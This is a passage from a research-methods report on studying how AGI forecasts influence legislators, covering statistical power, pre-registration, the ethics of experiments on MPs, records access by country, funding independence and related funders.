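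National parliaments are much smaller. With 650 members split into two groups of 325, an experiment could reliably detect only a rise from 10% to at least about 17.5%. Most emails are unlikely to have so large an effect, so finding no difference in one parliament would be weak evidence that the email had no effect. Researchers could run the same experiment in several parliaments and pool the results.

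Comparing two stories with each other is harder still. If 12% of offices responded to one and 13% to the other, detecting the difference would require about 17,000 offices per group. The 2021 email experiment could therefore have missed a modest difference between the effects of stories and expert information.

The formula also assumes that each office responds independently. If researchers brief whole committees, members will influence each other, and the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of a committee and r is the correlation between its members' responses. With 15 members and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.4, which raises the number needed from 1,770 to about 4,250 people per group.

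Surveys have a similar limit. In a random sample of 111 people, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so 38% and 32% would be too close to tell apart. The national security survey's 111 respondents were not a random sample, so its uncertainty is larger, and no formula can calculate it.

Researchers should decide in advance how small an effect would still matter. If they choose three points and the estimated range is −1 to +2, they have good evidence against an influence large enough to matter. If the range is −4 to +9, they have learned almost nothing, because it includes both zero and effects well above three points.

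### Publishing the plan first

Researchers should register their plan in advance, as the Schiffs did for the email experiment. The plan should name the narrative, the groups to compare, the outcome, the smallest effect of interest and the result that would count as evidence against influence. Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering every model and prompt, and reporting the results from all of them.

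A team can publish a standing plan for studying major warnings, since it can't register a study of a particular warning before it happens. The plan would define what counts as a major warning and specify which speeches the team will collect and for how many weeks afterwards. The team would then start collecting without first seeing whether the response was interesting. Historians need more freedom, because an unexpected letter in an archive may be the best evidence available, but they can still write down beforehand what each explanation predicts.

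### Experimenting on legislators

In November 2020 Rosie Campbell and Diane Bolet began sending every British MP two emails from invented constituents who asked about the economic effects of the pandemic. They varied the senders' party, job, gender and ethnicity to see whose emails got answers. Their university's ethics committee had required them to tell MPs afterwards and let them withdraw. *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness* (Campbell and Bolet, 2021) reports that many MPs were furious, with one calling the exercise "wholly disreputable", and that 161 of the 650 withdrew their data. Losing that many members would raise the smallest increase the study in the earlier example could detect from 17.5% to nearly 19%, and those who withdrew may differ from those who stayed.

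Campbell and Bolet still defend the design because MPs are unlikely to admit to ignoring poor or minority constituents. But they regret the timing and the distress they caused caseworkers, who had spent time on fake messages during an emergency. They advise researchers to plan how to explain the study and to review its timing formally. They also recommend that the senior researcher send all the emails, because junior colleagues received some of the abuse.

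Ethics committees disagree on the rules. *Ethics Audits in Cross-National Research* (Pedersen, Louwerse and Zittel, 2021) compares reviews of this kind of experiment in four countries. The German and Dutch teams did not have to tell politicians about the study. The Danish researchers cancelled theirs because their university would have let them use data only from politicians who opted in. The American Political Science Association accepts that covert research on powerful people may sometimes be permissible even when it does more than minimal harm.

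The public seems fairly tolerant of experiments on politicians. In *Using Citizen Voice to Evaluate Experiments on Politicians*, John, Kim and Soto-Tamayo (2023) described such studies to 8,040 British adults, who rated their acceptability at about 5.6 out of 7, whether or not the researchers used fake constituents. But the paper also cites an American survey with more negative results, and a Swedish one in which politicians objected more than citizens did.

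A study of AGI narratives can avoid most of this trouble because it doesn't need invented constituents. An institute can send a real report under its own name, as the think tank did in the 2021 experiment. Bischof, Cohen and colleagues review other designs that use less deception. The team would still be covertly recording who opens the report, so it should collect as little data as possible and never publish results for a named office.

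The larger ethical problem is that the experiment could itself influence politics. A researcher might persuade half a parliament that AGI is three years away, and that forecast could turn out to be wrong. The messages should therefore be accurate and include the main disagreements among experts. The team should not send them in the weeks before a relevant vote, and should eventually send every office the same material. A review board should be able to stop the study if the messages begin to affect a pending law.

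### Access to records in different countries

What researchers can study depends heavily on the country.

| Place | Records of contact | Drafts and internal papers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Published meetings of commissioners, senior staff and members of parliament | On request from the main institutions, with exceptions for some internal deliberations |
| United States | Quarterly lobbying returns that do not name the lawmakers contacted | On request from federal agencies, but not from Congress |
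| Britain | Published meetings of ministers and the most senior civil servants | On request from departments, which can often withhold policy advice |
| Canada | Monthly lobbying reports that name the senior officials and legislators contacted | On request from departments, but not cabinet papers |
| China | No comparable public register | On request from some government agencies, but not from the Communist Party |

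Canada is therefore a good place to study exposure, although it matters less to the development of AI than the United States or China. In the United States, state legislatures offer more cases than Congress, but their rules on records vary widely. Researchers should not conclude that AGI narratives have more influence in open countries merely because they can find more evidence there.

Requests for documents work best when they identify specific ones, as the attempts to trace Ursula von der Leyen's forecast suggest. Alexander Fanta made a successful request of this kind in *New rules regarding meetings with interest representatives* (Fanta), asking the Commission for the emails and guidelines behind its new duty to publish minutes. Such guidelines help researchers understand what officials write down and what they leave out.

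### What independence requires

Almost everyone who could fund this research has a stake in its findings. AI companies might like to hear that their forecasts inform governments but their lobbying does not distort policy. Campaigners who warn of extinction want evidence that their warnings work, and critics of the industry want evidence that hype has unduly influenced politicians. Governments may not want to learn that they based a budget on an AI executive's claims.

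Banning all funders with a stake in the results would leave little money, so it is more practical to set strict conditions on their funding. Researchers should publish the amount, the contract, and any part the funder played in choosing questions or respondents. The contract should let them publish any findings without the funder's approval. Several funders with opposing interests could also pay into a common fund managed by a university or research council. The Future of Life Institute's support for the national security survey would have raised fewer doubts if a sceptical organisation had paid half and helped to write the questions.

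Teams also need members who disagree about AGI. Someone who expects it soon and someone who thinks the idea is confused should agree on the design and write down their predictions before they collect data. A third person without strong views could hold the data until the team has settled how to analyze them. If the two still interpret the results differently, they can publish separate conclusions. This takes longer, but readers on either side would find it harder to dismiss the study.

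The team can release everything it used to study speeches, registers and drafts, including the prompts and a record of where the human coders disagreed, so that outsiders can check the work. Confidential surveys need more care, because an answer from "a former under secretary, aged 60 to 65" may identify one person. EU law also treats political opinions as especially sensitive personal data. A university could let approved researchers analyse such answers on a secure computer without taking copies away.

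### Existing funders and projects

No funder seems to run a programme to measure the influence of AGI narratives, though several fund closely related work. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation, invited proposals on what norms and institutions should oversee frontier AI, and on how power and social dynamics among industry, government and the public influence those norms and institutions. A study measuring who persuades whom about AGI would fit that call well.

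The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offered €2 million in 2026, in grants of up to €150,000, to organisations that would develop and test narratives about data centres, jobs and young people. The fund wants to counter what it sees as the industry's dominance of the debate. Its grantees might learn which stories move people to act, but because the programme exists to gain influence, a study of influence would have to include the fund among the groups it examines.

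In *Debating AI Existential Risk*, IHS invites social scientists to examine the social, political and economic mechanisms behind claims of AI risk. Most of the grants will not exceed $5,000. A $5,000 grant would pay for coding a large set of speeches with a language model, but it would cover only 33 interviews at $150 per participant, the rate paid in the national security survey. The Independent Social Research Foundation supports research fellowships and has a group called "Reframing AI" (ISRF, 2026). The group wants to redirect machine learning towards enhancing human intelligence, so it too begins with a view of what AI should become.

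Some groups are building the necessary skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Call for Applications* (2026) sought 15 to 20 political and other social scientists to train in AI governance, arguing that they are largely absent from the debate. Sociologists and other scholars have also formed a "hype studies" group, which held its first conference in Barcelona in September 2025. In *Will the bubble burst?* (Michalec, 2025), a member reports that the group has received money from a European association for the study of science and technology and from a British research council. The group would need a more neutral term than "hype" to study forecasts that may prove accurate.

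Existing organisations could supply much of the data. Transparency International EU's website, Integrity Watch EU, updates most of its lobbying data daily. OpenSecrets and Public Citizen analyse American lobbying returns, and the Forecasting Research Institute already surveys the same experts repeatedly. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026) reports that companies accounted for 40% of meetings with commissioners' offices in 2025, trade associations for 29% and NGOs for 16%. These figures cover meetings on every subject, so researchers would still have to read the minutes and mark the meetings at which anyone made a forecast about AI.
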